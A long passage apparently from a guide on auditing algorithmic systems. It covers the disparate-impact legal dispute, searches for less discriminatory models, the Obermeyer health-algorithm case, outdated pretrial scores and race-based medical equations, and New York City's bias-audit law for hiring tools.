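American lawyers now disagree about how strong the employer's evidence has to be. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, defends the long-standing view that an employer must show its test measures what the job requires. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, advised the EEOC that the agency's version of this view is unconstitutional.

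| | Long-standing reading | Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The worker identifies the practice and shows that it produces the gap | The same, with facts pointing to that practice from the start of the lawsuit |
| Need | The employer produces evidence that the practice is related to the job | The practice only has to be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose |
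| Alternative | The worker must prove that one exists, but the 1978 Guidelines also expected employers to look | The worker must prove that it works equally well, including on cost; if this is reasonably debatable, the employer wins |
| Role of intent | An unjustified barrier is illegal whatever the motive | A disparity matters as evidence of likely intent |

The Office mainly worries that employers who fear a lawsuit over statistics will start making decisions by race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam and the city threw out the results. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the city had no strong reason to think it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office adds that employers are always under this pressure because nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group.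 It also says the government may not push private companies to discriminate.

The Office considers disparate impact constitutional only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case in which the Supreme Court read a voting-rights law in a similar way. It also objects to the burden of the 1978 Guidelines, which listed 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone.

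Burrows answers that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparities and protects people of every race equally. An employer can therefore keep a job-related test that excludes more of one group, unless a less discriminatory alternative exists. She considers *Callais* irrelevant because it concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing an electoral district. She also stresses that Congress reaffirmed the doctrine by large majorities in 1991. Burrows and other former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed" in a July 1 statement, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

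New Haven does show that the pressure on employers is real, but the city lost, so there was already a legal remedy against employers who overreact. The Office's reading is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because it presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, and these are close to what the Court struck down in 1971. The Office replies that Duke Power posed a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. This is plausible as history, but the Court ruled against the company without overturning the finding that it had no such intent. It is unclear whether today's justices would follow *Griggs* or extend *Callais*.

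### What the opinion changes

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a statute, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue. The EEOC had already planned to close almost all complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. Crowell & Moring expects, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), that the agency will send workers with such complaints straight to court without investigating. Those workers would then have to get the vendor's records themselves.

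The Office left age discrimination out of its opinion, which matters for Derek Mobley's claims against Workday. Age discrimination law has its own, easier defence, which lets the employer rely on any reasonable factor other than age.

The EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8 to rescind the 1978 Guidelines, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. It had planned to issue a final rule slightly earlier, in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Such a rule normally takes effect only after publication in the Federal Register, where anyone relying on the Guidelines can check the date.

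Some of the Guidelines' requirements may outlast the vote. The EEOC is handling the duty to keep records of applicants' race, sex and ethnicity separately, and has planned only to propose ending it. DirectEmployers (2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House's regulatory office renewed its approval of that record-keeping until June 2029. The EEOC also said its rescission does not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. One of those agencies, the federal personnel office OPM, has removed the Guidelines from its own rules but still requires hiring practices to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis.

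National Law Review points out that employers lose an accepted method of proving their defence but can still be sued. Courts may keep using the same principles because they reflect decades of research on testing. An auditor should therefore still collect evidence of job-relatedness, and report it separately from any legal conclusion so that readers on either side of the dispute can use it.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

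The third question, whether something else would work equally well with a smaller disparity, used to be largely hypothetical. An employer could hardly run two hiring processes on the same applicants. With software, an auditor can run hundreds of versions on the same past applications and compare them. Lawyers call a version that serves the purpose about as well with a smaller gap a *less discriminatory alternative*. A search goes roughly as follows:

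1. Write down what the system is for, how to measure success, and how large a loss of accuracy still counts as "about as well".
2. Measure the current model's accuracy and disparity on cases that nobody used to build it.
3. Produce alternatives. The developer can predict a different outcome, remove a variable that acts as a proxy, add better information, or retrain with a penalty for disparity. An employer that only rents the software can change the instructions, the cut-off or the way recruiters use the scores.
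4. Plot each version with accuracy on one axis and the impact ratio on the other. Discard any version that another one beats on both.
5. Test the remaining versions on fresh cases, then choose.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids US employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. An alternative meant to reduce a disparity therefore has to apply the same rule to everyone.

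Suppose the search leaves these three models, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. For simplicity, every model selects 500 people from the first group.

| | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Selected from the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80% | 0.70 | 350 |
| Model B | 80% | 0.85 | 425 |
| Model C | 78% | 0.95 | 475 |

Model B advances 75 more people from the second group without making more mistakes overall. At least that part of the current gap is unnecessary, and the employer can no longer defend it by pointing to accuracy. Before recommending B, the auditor should check what kinds of mistakes it makes, because two models can both be right 80 percent of the time even if one mostly rejects good candidates and the other mostly advances weak ones.

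Choosing between B and C requires a value judgement. C advances another 50 people from the second group but makes 40 more mistakes among the 2,000 applicants. If a mistake means a wasted half-hour interview, many employers would accept the extra mistakes. If the tool selects airline pilots, they probably wouldn't. The auditor can describe the tradeoff, but someone accountable for the hiring has to decide whether to accept it.

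The conclusion can depend on the margin from step 1. An auditor who treats models within two points of each other as equally good will conclude that C is a valid alternative and that B's remaining gap is unnecessary too. With a margin of one point, C is no longer a valid alternative. The auditor should therefore set the margin before seeing any results.

If the employer still has time to interview only 850 people, an impact ratio of 0.85 means selecting about 459 from the first group and 391 from the second, so some 40 people from the first group would lose places they would otherwise have had. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, but it also treats refusing an equally effective alternative as a sign of discriminatory intent. An employer that has found model B could therefore be accused of discrimination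 whether or not it adopts the model. Employers are probably safer comparing models before putting one into use, when nobody has yet earned a result that they would be taking away, and recording the business reasons for their choice.

### How far to search

Two studies examine how well such searches work. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) take a credit model with a simple scoring formula and search for the formula with the smallest disparity among those whose error rates the lender will tolerate. Their method either returns a better formula or proves that none exists. When applied to real consumer-finance data, it found models with unnecessary disparities.

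The proof is useful to a lender accused of not looking hard enough. But it covers only formulas that add up weighted variables, using the variables and data the lender supplied. A different type of model, or the same type with one more piece of information about applicants, might still do better.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) are more cautious in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They show that someone with a fixed set of past cases can almost always find a model with a smaller gap and the same accuracy on those cases, because the outcomes are already known. Such a model may only fit the quirks of those cases and do no better on new applicants, so a plaintiff who presents one has proved very little.

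Luck has a similar effect when a search covers many models. Suppose 100 models all have a true impact ratio of 0.70, and the auditor measures each on a separate sample of 1,000 applicants per group. The highest measured ratio will typically be about 0.80. The measured ratios vary less when all the models are tested on the same applicants, but the model with the best result still tends to look better than it is, so it needs a second test on fresh cases.

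Small differences in accuracy are just as uncertain. If B is right in 1,600 of 2,000 past cases and C in 1,560, whether the gap is significant depends on how often only one model is right. McNemar's test, which compares pairs of applicants with different names, also works for pairs of models. If only one model is right in 200 of the cases, the test statistic is 7.6, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. With 500 such cases, it is 3.0, and C may be as accurate as B.

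Limited resources also restrict how thorough a search can be. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the model with the least disparity at a given level of performance is, in general, a problem with no known efficient solution. This matters less in practice because they also found that approximate searches, which take little computation, do well at finding improvements. They conclude that no formula can define a sufficient search and that the standard has to be what is reasonable. A bank that makes millions of lending decisions can reasonably test hundreds of models, while trying two or three settings may be enough for a shop that hires six people a year. In both cases, the auditor should report how many versions the search covered and why it stopped.

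They also warn that an alternative can satisfy the company and shrink the gap while making people worse off. The current model in the example could reach a ratio of 0.85 by selecting 412 people from the first group instead of 500 and still only 350 from the second, which would help nobody in the second group. In lending, a model might close a gap by approving people who then default and damage their credit ratings. The audit should therefore report what happens to each group under each alternative, as well as the ratio between the groups.

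### A health model that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known case of an avoidable disparity comes from medicine. US hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses, and use software to find them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared one such product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital with the patients' medical records. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

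The software was built to predict next year's medical spending. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This happened because spending is a poor proxy for illness. Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care.

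The three questions fit this case well, although Title VII doesn't cover patients. Choosing to predict spending caused the gap. Whether that choice served a real need depends on how strict the standard is. Expensive patients tend to be ill, and the programmes were partly meant to save money, so predicting spending was surely "rational, convenient, or helpful". Under a stricter standard, someone who asked for evidence that these predictions identified the patients with the greatest medical need would have found the problem.

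To answer the third question, the researchers trained three models on the same data to predict three different things, then looked at the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| The model predicts | Share of these patients who are Black | Their share of all spending | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending, such as emergency visits | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
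| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black and found more of the illness. It was worse only at finding expensive patients. If the programme exists to help the sickest people, the original model's disparity was largely unnecessary. If it exists to cut costs, the hospital faces a choice like the one between models B and C, though avoidable spending may then be better to predict than total spending.

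The company that made the software repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a combination of health and spending. This reduced excess untreated need among Black patients, measured as extra chronic conditions at the same score, by 84 percent. Patients who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are under the new target, because records contain only diagnosed conditions.

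No variable in the model looked suspicious, and retraining the same model with a disparity penalty might have missed the cause. An auditor should therefore ask early what the model predicts and how this differs from what the organisation wants to know. In hiring, similar mistakes include predicting whom managers used to hire, or who stayed longest, instead of who did the job well.

### Harm that falls on everyone

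A system can treat all groups alike and still do unnecessary harm. An auditor looks for this harm by asking the third question again, without comparing groups.

Suppose a bank's fraud software freezes 1,000 accounts a month for three days each, which stops 100 frauds but leaves 900 innocent customers unable to pay for food or rent. If the bank could stop the same 100 frauds by holding only the suspicious payment and telephoning the customer, freezing the accounts is an unnecessary harm. A bias audit would not detect this harm if the freezes were spread evenly by race and sex.

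Now suppose telephoning isn't possible, but the bank could raise the score at which it freezes an account. It would then freeze 400 accounts and stop 90 frauds. This would spare 590 innocent customers but let ten more people be defrauded. Neither option is clearly better, so the auditor can't call the harm unnecessary from the numbers alone.

#### The American test of unfairness

Under US consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice as *unfair* if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A small injury to many people can be substantial. Customers of the imaginary bank can't avoid the freeze, because they don't know what triggers it. The freeze might still be justified if the fraud it prevents is worth the trouble it causes, but that is hard to argue when there is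 a cheap alternative.

The FTC applied the test to AI in December 2023, when it accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of carelessly using facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. False matches had led staff to follow, search or publicly accuse innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The FTC said Rite Aid had not taken basic precautions such as testing the system's accuracy or excluding poor-quality photographs. Those precautions would have prevented much of the harm while still allowing stores to catch shoplifters. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

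The FTC had also alleged that false matches were more common in areas with many Black or Asian residents. On August 7, 2026, however, the agency announced that it would no longer bring cases based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination", according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. The FTC still treats unfairness as a consumer-protection rule, so it can still bring a case over a harm like the frozen accounts, but not over a disparity alone.

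#### European proportionality

European courts ask something similar when a public authority interferes with people's rights, and employers there face a related test for indirect discrimination. A measure is *proportionate* if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a legitimate aim.
2. It helps to achieve that aim.
3. No less harmful measure would achieve the aim equally well.
4. The harm isn't excessive in relation to the aim.

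The third condition matches the definition of unnecessary harm. In the American test, alternatives matter only as part of weighing overall costs and benefits, so a practice with very large benefits could pass even if the company could have avoided the harm cheaply. European judges can reject such a practice under the third condition without deciding how valuable its benefits are.

The fourth condition covers harms that an auditor would miss by checking only for alternatives. Suppose a city could find a few more benefit cheats only by reading every claimant's private messages. The harm would be "necessary", because no gentler method would catch them, but a court could still find it excessive. One strength of the American test is that it requires the auditor to ask whether people could have protected themselves. A warning or a simple way to opt out may be enough for a film recommendation, but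 it doesn't help someone who has to use the only benefits office in town.

### Compared with what, and who decides

All these tests need a *baseline*, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. A hiring model that favours white names by one percentage point would be better than the large US employers in the field experiment, whose gap was about two points, but worse than a neutral model. Vendors prefer the comparison with employers, which is the right one for deciding whether to switch the software off if human recruiters would take over. To decide whether the remaining gap is unnecessary, the auditor has to compare the model with the best feasible alternative.

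The people who benefit from a system are often not the people it harms. The bank's fraud software saves every customer a little in fees but blocks 900 of them from their money. Adding up pounds or dollars hides this difference, as well as how much more a three-day freeze hurts someone with no savings. Some harms also have no obvious monetary value. US regulators have traditionally given little weight to distress by itself, whereas the people in the search-engine workshops worried about how results portray social groups. An audit report should list who bears each harm, how many people that is, how badly it affects them and whether it is reversible, so that the decision-maker can see what a single total would leave out.

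Deciding which purposes count as legitimate may be the hardest choice, because an organisation that defines its purpose narrowly enough can make any practice look necessary. For example, if the purpose of the health software was to predict spending, no alternative could have served it better. The Office of Legal Counsel would give employers wide latitude to set their own goals, except that it does not accept racial diversity as a business need. European judges can reject an aim outright but seldom do.

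Auditors have no authority to choose an organisation's goals, but they don't have to accept how it words them. They can ask what the organisation told patients, applicants or voters the system was for, and test the system against that purpose. If a hospital advertises its programme as help for the sickest patients, it can't reasonably defend the software as a way to find the most expensive ones. When managers, staff and the people affected describe the purpose differently, the auditor should test the system against each description and name the person who chose between them.

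## Checking whether a rule or model is out of date

An *outdated rule* is a rule or model still in use although the facts, data or reasons behind it no longer hold. Software makes it more likely that an organisation will keep applying such a rule for years, because nobody has to think about a rule that runs automatically. The harm an outdated rule does is often unnecessary and may fall mostly on one group.

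Rules go out of date in four ways, and each needs its own test:

| What changed | Sign to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The population: the system handles different people from those in its training data | A new office or advertising channel, or a sudden rise or fall in cases | Compare the inputs then and now |
| The relation between inputs and outcome: similar people now behave or fare differently | A new law, service or recession since the data ended | Compare predictions with outcomes, year by year |
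| The science | New professional guidance, or a rule that rests only on old studies | Review the original evidence |
| The purpose | Nobody can say what the step is for, or staff routinely ignore it | Ask what would be lost without it |

Suppose an employer's software rejects applicants who live more than 30 miles away, because staff once had to reach a depot by six in the morning. If staff now work from home, the employer would lose nothing by dropping the rule. Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal this, because it still measures distances correctly.

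For changes in the population, credit analysts often use the *population stability index*. The auditor sorts people into bands, such as age groups, and adds up the following for every band:

(share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

If half the applicants were under 30 when the developer built the model and 70 percent are now, the population stability index is 0.17. By convention, a value below 0.1 indicates a minor change and one above 0.25 a serious change. The index measures only how much the applicants have changed, and the model may still work well for them.

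A policy change can alter which people a system assesses. When California courts cut bail to zero for many offences in 2020, police and jails released many people without the usual risk assessment (Sonoma County, 2023), so the people still being assessed were a different group. Moving a model to a new place can also change the population it assesses. More than 50 jurisdictions adopted a pretrial tool from Ohio, but according to a report from Yolo County, California, such tools may predict less accurately for populations other than the one they were built on.

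### When 30 percent becomes 15 percent

A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is harder to see, because the applicants and their scores can look the same as ever. Suppose a court uses a score that predicts how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and supervises everyone with a score of 25 percent or more. In the training years the score was calibrated, so 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent missed a hearing. Then the court starts sending text reminders, which halve the risk for everyone:

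| Score | Defendants | Missed a hearing in the training years | Miss a hearing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 15 (5%) |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 25 (10%) |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 30 (15%) |
| 40% | 120 | 48 | 24 (20%) |
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 20 (25%) |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 15 (30%) |

The court still supervises the 450 people who score 30 percent or more, but only 130 of them now have a risk of at least 25 percent. It supervises the other 320 for a risk it had decided to tolerate. The court could fix this by halving every score or raising the cut-off to 50 percent.

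The usual measure of a tool's accuracy, the *AUC*, would barely show the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed a hearing had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. In this example the AUC falls only from 0.71 to 0.68, because people with higher scores are still more likely to miss a hearing. An auditor therefore has to compare the predicted and actual rates of missed hearings at each score, for each year.

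About 65 defendants with a score of 30 percent would be enough to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall this large. Detecting a fall from 30 to 27 percent would take about 1,800 defendants, which is more than many courts see at one score in several years.

### Pretrial scores and "zombie predictions"

In *Danger Ahead* (2018), John Logan Koepke and David Robinson argued that bail risk scores across the United States were out of date. Courts were reforming bail while adopting scores built on records from before the reforms. Koepke and Robinson called the results "zombie predictions". If a court now sends reminders or helps people get to hearings, a score built on older cases will make defendants look riskier than they are.

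Later validations support the general worry more than they support the predicted direction. Researchers built the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool in 2012 using data on 2,000 defendants. *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project* (Terranova and Ward, 2020) tested it on 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016. The AUC was 0.58 for a new arrest or missed hearing, and only 0.54 for missed hearings alone.

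Whether the tool overstated the risk depends on what counts as missing court. If the original missed-court rates still held for the later mix of risk categories, the overall rate would be 24 percent. The actual rate was 30 percent counting every missed hearing, and 20 percent counting only those that led to a formal sanction such as a warrant. Terranova and Ward recommended a new version that drops the questions about home ownership and mental-health treatment and adds past missed hearings. A pilot version had an AUC of 0.65.

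In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, the drift was in the opposite direction, with more people missing court over time. Since 2017 the county has used the Public Safety Assessment, a national tool that gives defendants one score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for a new arrest. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) analysed 22,387 felony cases. About 11 percent of people with the lowest score missed court, compared with 45 percent of those with the highest, so the score still separated people by risk. But the overall rate of missing court rose from 19.7 percent before the pandemic to 29.7 percent during it and 33.5 percent afterwards. The last figure deserves less weight because it comes from cases that opened and closed within about eight weeks.

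In March 2022 the state's supreme court ordered extra status hearings for people on release, which gave them more chances to miss one. The researchers think this is probably the main cause of the rise in missed hearings, so defendants had not necessarily become less reliable. The old rates would now be too low, but a judge who sees only a score from 1 to 6 can't notice this unless someone publishes the current rate for each score.

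The age input also looks out of place. The tool adds points for being 22 or younger, but age had no significant correlation with new arrests in the county, and the correlation had already been weak in a 2021 study. In South Dakota, *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommended limiting the use of the tool's missed-court score, which tracked actual missed hearings differently for men and women.

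### The race adjustment in kidney tests

A rule can also become outdated when experts reconsider the science behind it. A clear example is a medical equation that delayed kidney transplants for Black Americans.

Doctors judge kidney disease by how fast the kidneys filter blood. This is hard to measure, so laboratories estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The first widely used equation appeared in 1999 and raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21 percent. A 2009 successor reduced that increase to 16 percent.

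The original justification for adjusting kidney function estimates by race was that Black people have more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026). Some studies had found higher creatinine in Black participants than in others whose kidneys worked equally well, but *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) notes that these studies included few Black patients. David Jones, a Harvard professor who studies the culture of medicine, said in *Is the patient Black?* (The Markup, 2025) that doctors introduced many such adjustments to do well by Black patients, but didn't check carefully enough how they worked in practice.

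The adjustment did most damage at one threshold. US patients can start to earn waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the equation that replaced the old ones in 2021. For a man with raised creatinine, it comes to:

estimate = 142 × 0.9938^age ÷ (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^1.2

The 2021 equation estimates kidney function at 19.1 for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre. The 2009 equation gave 18.0 if he wasn't Black and 20.8 if he was. An estimate of 20 or below lets a patient start earning waiting time for a kidney transplant, so under the 2009 equation a white man could be earning it while a Black man of the same age with the same blood test was not.

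#### Replacing the equation

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to reconsider the adjustment. It spent ten months weighing the accuracy of the alternatives and their consequences for care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, and recommended that US laboratories switch to the new equation immediately. Some doctors thought removing race was an unscientific concession to activists. Others replied that a yes-or-no box for race, which ignores ancestry and social circumstances, lacked scientific merit.

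*CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests for people with diabetes, reports that the new equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black people and overestimates it in others, for whom the 2009 version was more accurate. The example shows why, since the new result of 19.1 lies between the two old ones. The task force's decision therefore rested partly on its interpretation of the science and partly on a judgement about which errors do more harm. Testing for cystatin C, a blood protein whose level doesn't depend on race, is a way to reduce the errors rather than shift them between groups.

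#### Giving back the waiting time

The US transplant network banned race-adjusted estimates in July 2022. The ban helped new patients but not those who had already joined the list late. In January 2023 the network therefore gave hospitals a year to find every Black candidate on their lists whom the adjustment had delayed, and to apply to restore their lost waiting time. For each candidate, the hospital had to produce an old test result that was above 20 with the adjustment and would have been 20 or lower without it.

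A national study compared transplant rates before and after this change, using records from January 2022 to June 2025. More than 21,000 Black candidates received credit, with a median of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them got a kidney during the study. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings soon after the policy began and then levelled off. The rate for other patients didn't change significantly.

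An outside commentary probably went too far in taking this as a sign that the correction had harmed nobody else. Priority for scarce organs depends on waiting time, so moving some people up must move others down. But the total number of transplants was growing, which may have hidden or offset the harm to those moved down.

Fewer than a third of Black candidates got any credit. Some had no early results to find, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. For others the records existed somewhere, but the hospital couldn't get them. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues traced all 274 patients whom the network had identified as candidates for credit:

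| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying test result in the hospital's records | 104 |
| Already removed from the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 gained an average of 2.7 years, and one gained 21. A software update can change an equation, but repairing the effects of the old one depends on whether someone kept the inputs. An auditor who finds an outdated rule should therefore immediately ask the organisation to preserve the records behind past decisions.

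### Lung tests: gains and losses in several directions

Lower estimates of kidney function clearly helped transplant candidates, but a similar change to lung tests had more mixed effects. In the most common lung test, a patient blows into a spirometer, and software compares the result with what is normal for someone of the same age, sex and height. Equations published in 2012 also used race and set a lower normal value for Black patients, so a weak result could count as normal.

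Low lung function is associated with a higher risk of death regardless of race, and adjusting for race did not improve predictions of illness or of complications after surgery, according to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*. In April 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended using the same lung function equation for people of all races.

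*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied the old and new equations to the same patients and found that the new ones raised the number of Black patients classed as having restricted lungs by nearly 40 percent. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that, in a hospital serving many poorer patients, fewer Black patients had normal results under the new equations, while more white and Hispanic patients did.

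An abnormal result can help or harm someone, depending on how it is used. It can qualify a patient for treatment, disability pay or a place on a transplant list, but it can also lead a surgeon to refuse an operation or disqualify someone from a job that involves breathing apparatus. A change of equation might therefore cause a white miner whose result becomes normal to lose a disability claim, or end the career of a Black firefighter whose result becomes abnormal. An auditor can't reduce these effects to one verdict on the equation, and should assess each use of the result separately. A clinic might also reconsider its thresholds for surgery, since doctors chose them with the old equations in mind.

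Despite its name, the replacement "race-neutral" equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones, as *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains. It also covers only spirometry. Measurements of lung volume and of how well gas passes into the blood still use norms derived solely from European populations, so the same patient's report can mix revised and unrevised rules. *From Recommendation to Reality* reports that most surveyed clinicians supported the change, but only half could correctly say how it would alter the results.

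### Why staleness is hard to measure

*Outcomes are missing for people who were refused.* Severson and Ferguson had to leave out 9,901 closed cases because the defendants had spent no time in the community and so could not have missed court. If judges detained the riskiest people at each score, those released would miss court less often than the score predicts, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the score overstates risk. As with hiring tools, the remedy is to accept a small random sample of the people who would otherwise be refused, where that is safe.

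*A prediction can change what it predicts.* In Bernalillo County, people for whom the tool recommended three increasingly strict levels of supervision missed court at almost the same rates (28.6, 29.2 and 29.3 percent). Supervision may have lowered the riskier groups' rates to match the others, or the tool may be unable to tell these groups apart. To find out, an auditor would have to compare people who had the same score but received different levels of supervision, preferably assigned at random, since judges may have had good reasons for treating them differently.

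*A model trained on old decisions learns the old rules.* A model trained to predict which kidney patients doctors referred for a transplant between 2010 and 2020 would learn to refer Black patients later, even though the race adjustment is now gone. If the data omitted race, the model might still learn this through proxies. It would also score well on other decisions from those years. The auditor should test it only on decisions made after the rule changed or, better, on which patients needed a transplant.

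*People may call a rule obsolete when they simply dislike it.* Many doctors and hospitals are resisting the removal of race from medical formulas, and The Markup counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in some way as of March 2025. Some of them may predict better with race than without it. An auditor can check what a dispute is about by asking each side what evidence would change its mind. A critic who would object to a pretrial score even if it predicted perfectly is objecting to its purpose. That objection is legitimate, but it doesn't show that the score is out of date. A defender who would keep the score even if it failed validation isn't relying on its accuracy.

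### When to keep an old rule

There are good reasons to change rules slowly. People plan around them, and an agency that changes its criteria every year will treat similar applicants differently depending on when they applied. Old rules may also serve purposes that nobody wrote down. G. K. Chesterton advised in 1929 against removing a fence before finding out why someone had put it there. The 30-mile rule, for example, might also keep out applicants from a state where the employer isn't registered to pay tax.

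But keeping a rule until someone proves it useless lets the harm continue, and the people it harms seldom have the data to prove this. A *trial removal* can usually show whether the rule is still needed. The employer decides how many extra problems would justify keeping the rule, then ignores distance for a randomly chosen half of its applicants and compares the two groups of hires after six months. If a mistake would be dangerous, the software can first process every case both with and without the rule, while staff act only on the result with the rule. This shows whose treatment would change, but not how the change would affect them.

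A rule with an *expiry date* lapses on a set day unless someone renews it with new evidence, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep it. This suits rules that deny people money, work or liberty. It is riskier for a safety check, which could lapse because nobody had time to do the study. For safety checks, a compulsory review date seems better, because the rule stays in force until someone decides. Either arrangement can become a formality if the people who run the rule also renew it, so the renewal should include the observed results for each year and group.

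The main safeguard for predictive tools is *scheduled revalidation*. Severson and Ferguson report that the US association of pretrial agencies recommends it every two to three years. But rules can change between scheduled checks. New Mexico's order for extra hearings came in March 2022, well before the county's 2021 validation was due for renewal. An organisation should therefore also list events that trigger an earlier check, such as a new law, a new group of users or a change in how staff record the outcome. A county with too few cases to test its own tool can pool them with those of similar neighbours.

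## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

Scheduled re-checking is voluntary for most predictive tools, but New York City has made a version of it compulsory for hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 of 2021 has required employers there to have certain tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

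### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to *automated employment decision tools*, or AEDTs. *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), in AGORA's archived copy, defines an AEDT as software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion. The definition excludes spreadsheets and junk-mail filters.

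DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially assist" to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. If an employer gives a résumé score 40 percent of the weight and a written test and a reference check 30 percent each, the scoring software is an AEDT. The same software isn't an AEDT if the employer weights all three equally, although its score may still determine who gets an interview.

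The law also applies only if a computer helped choose the tool's inputs and their weights. Groves and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this excludes a formula with hand-set weights, even if someone set them to discriminate. Using a formula designed to discriminate would be illegal under other laws, but it would not need an audit under this one.

The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not vendors, mainly because few vendors are within the city's jurisdiction. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers jobs done at least part-time at an office in the city, and fully remote jobs that belong to such an office. The law applies to screening at any stage, but only of people who have applied for a specific position. An employer therefore does not need an audit to use software that searches a résumé database for people to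 invite to apply, even if the software rarely suggests women.

### What the employer has to do

Before using an AEDT, an employer must make sure that an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't be anyone who helped develop, sell or use the tool, or anyone who works for the employer or vendor or has a financial interest in either. DCWP doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure the audit was done.

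The employer then posts a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their results, and how many applicants the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this information online until six months after it last used the tool.

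At least ten business days before using an AEDT, an employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can put the notice in the job advertisement, send it by post or email, or display it on its website. A website notice doesn't have to mention a particular job, so a notice posted last year covers a job that opens today, and an applicant can receive a score within minutes of applying. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, if there is one, but DCWP does not require employers to offer one.

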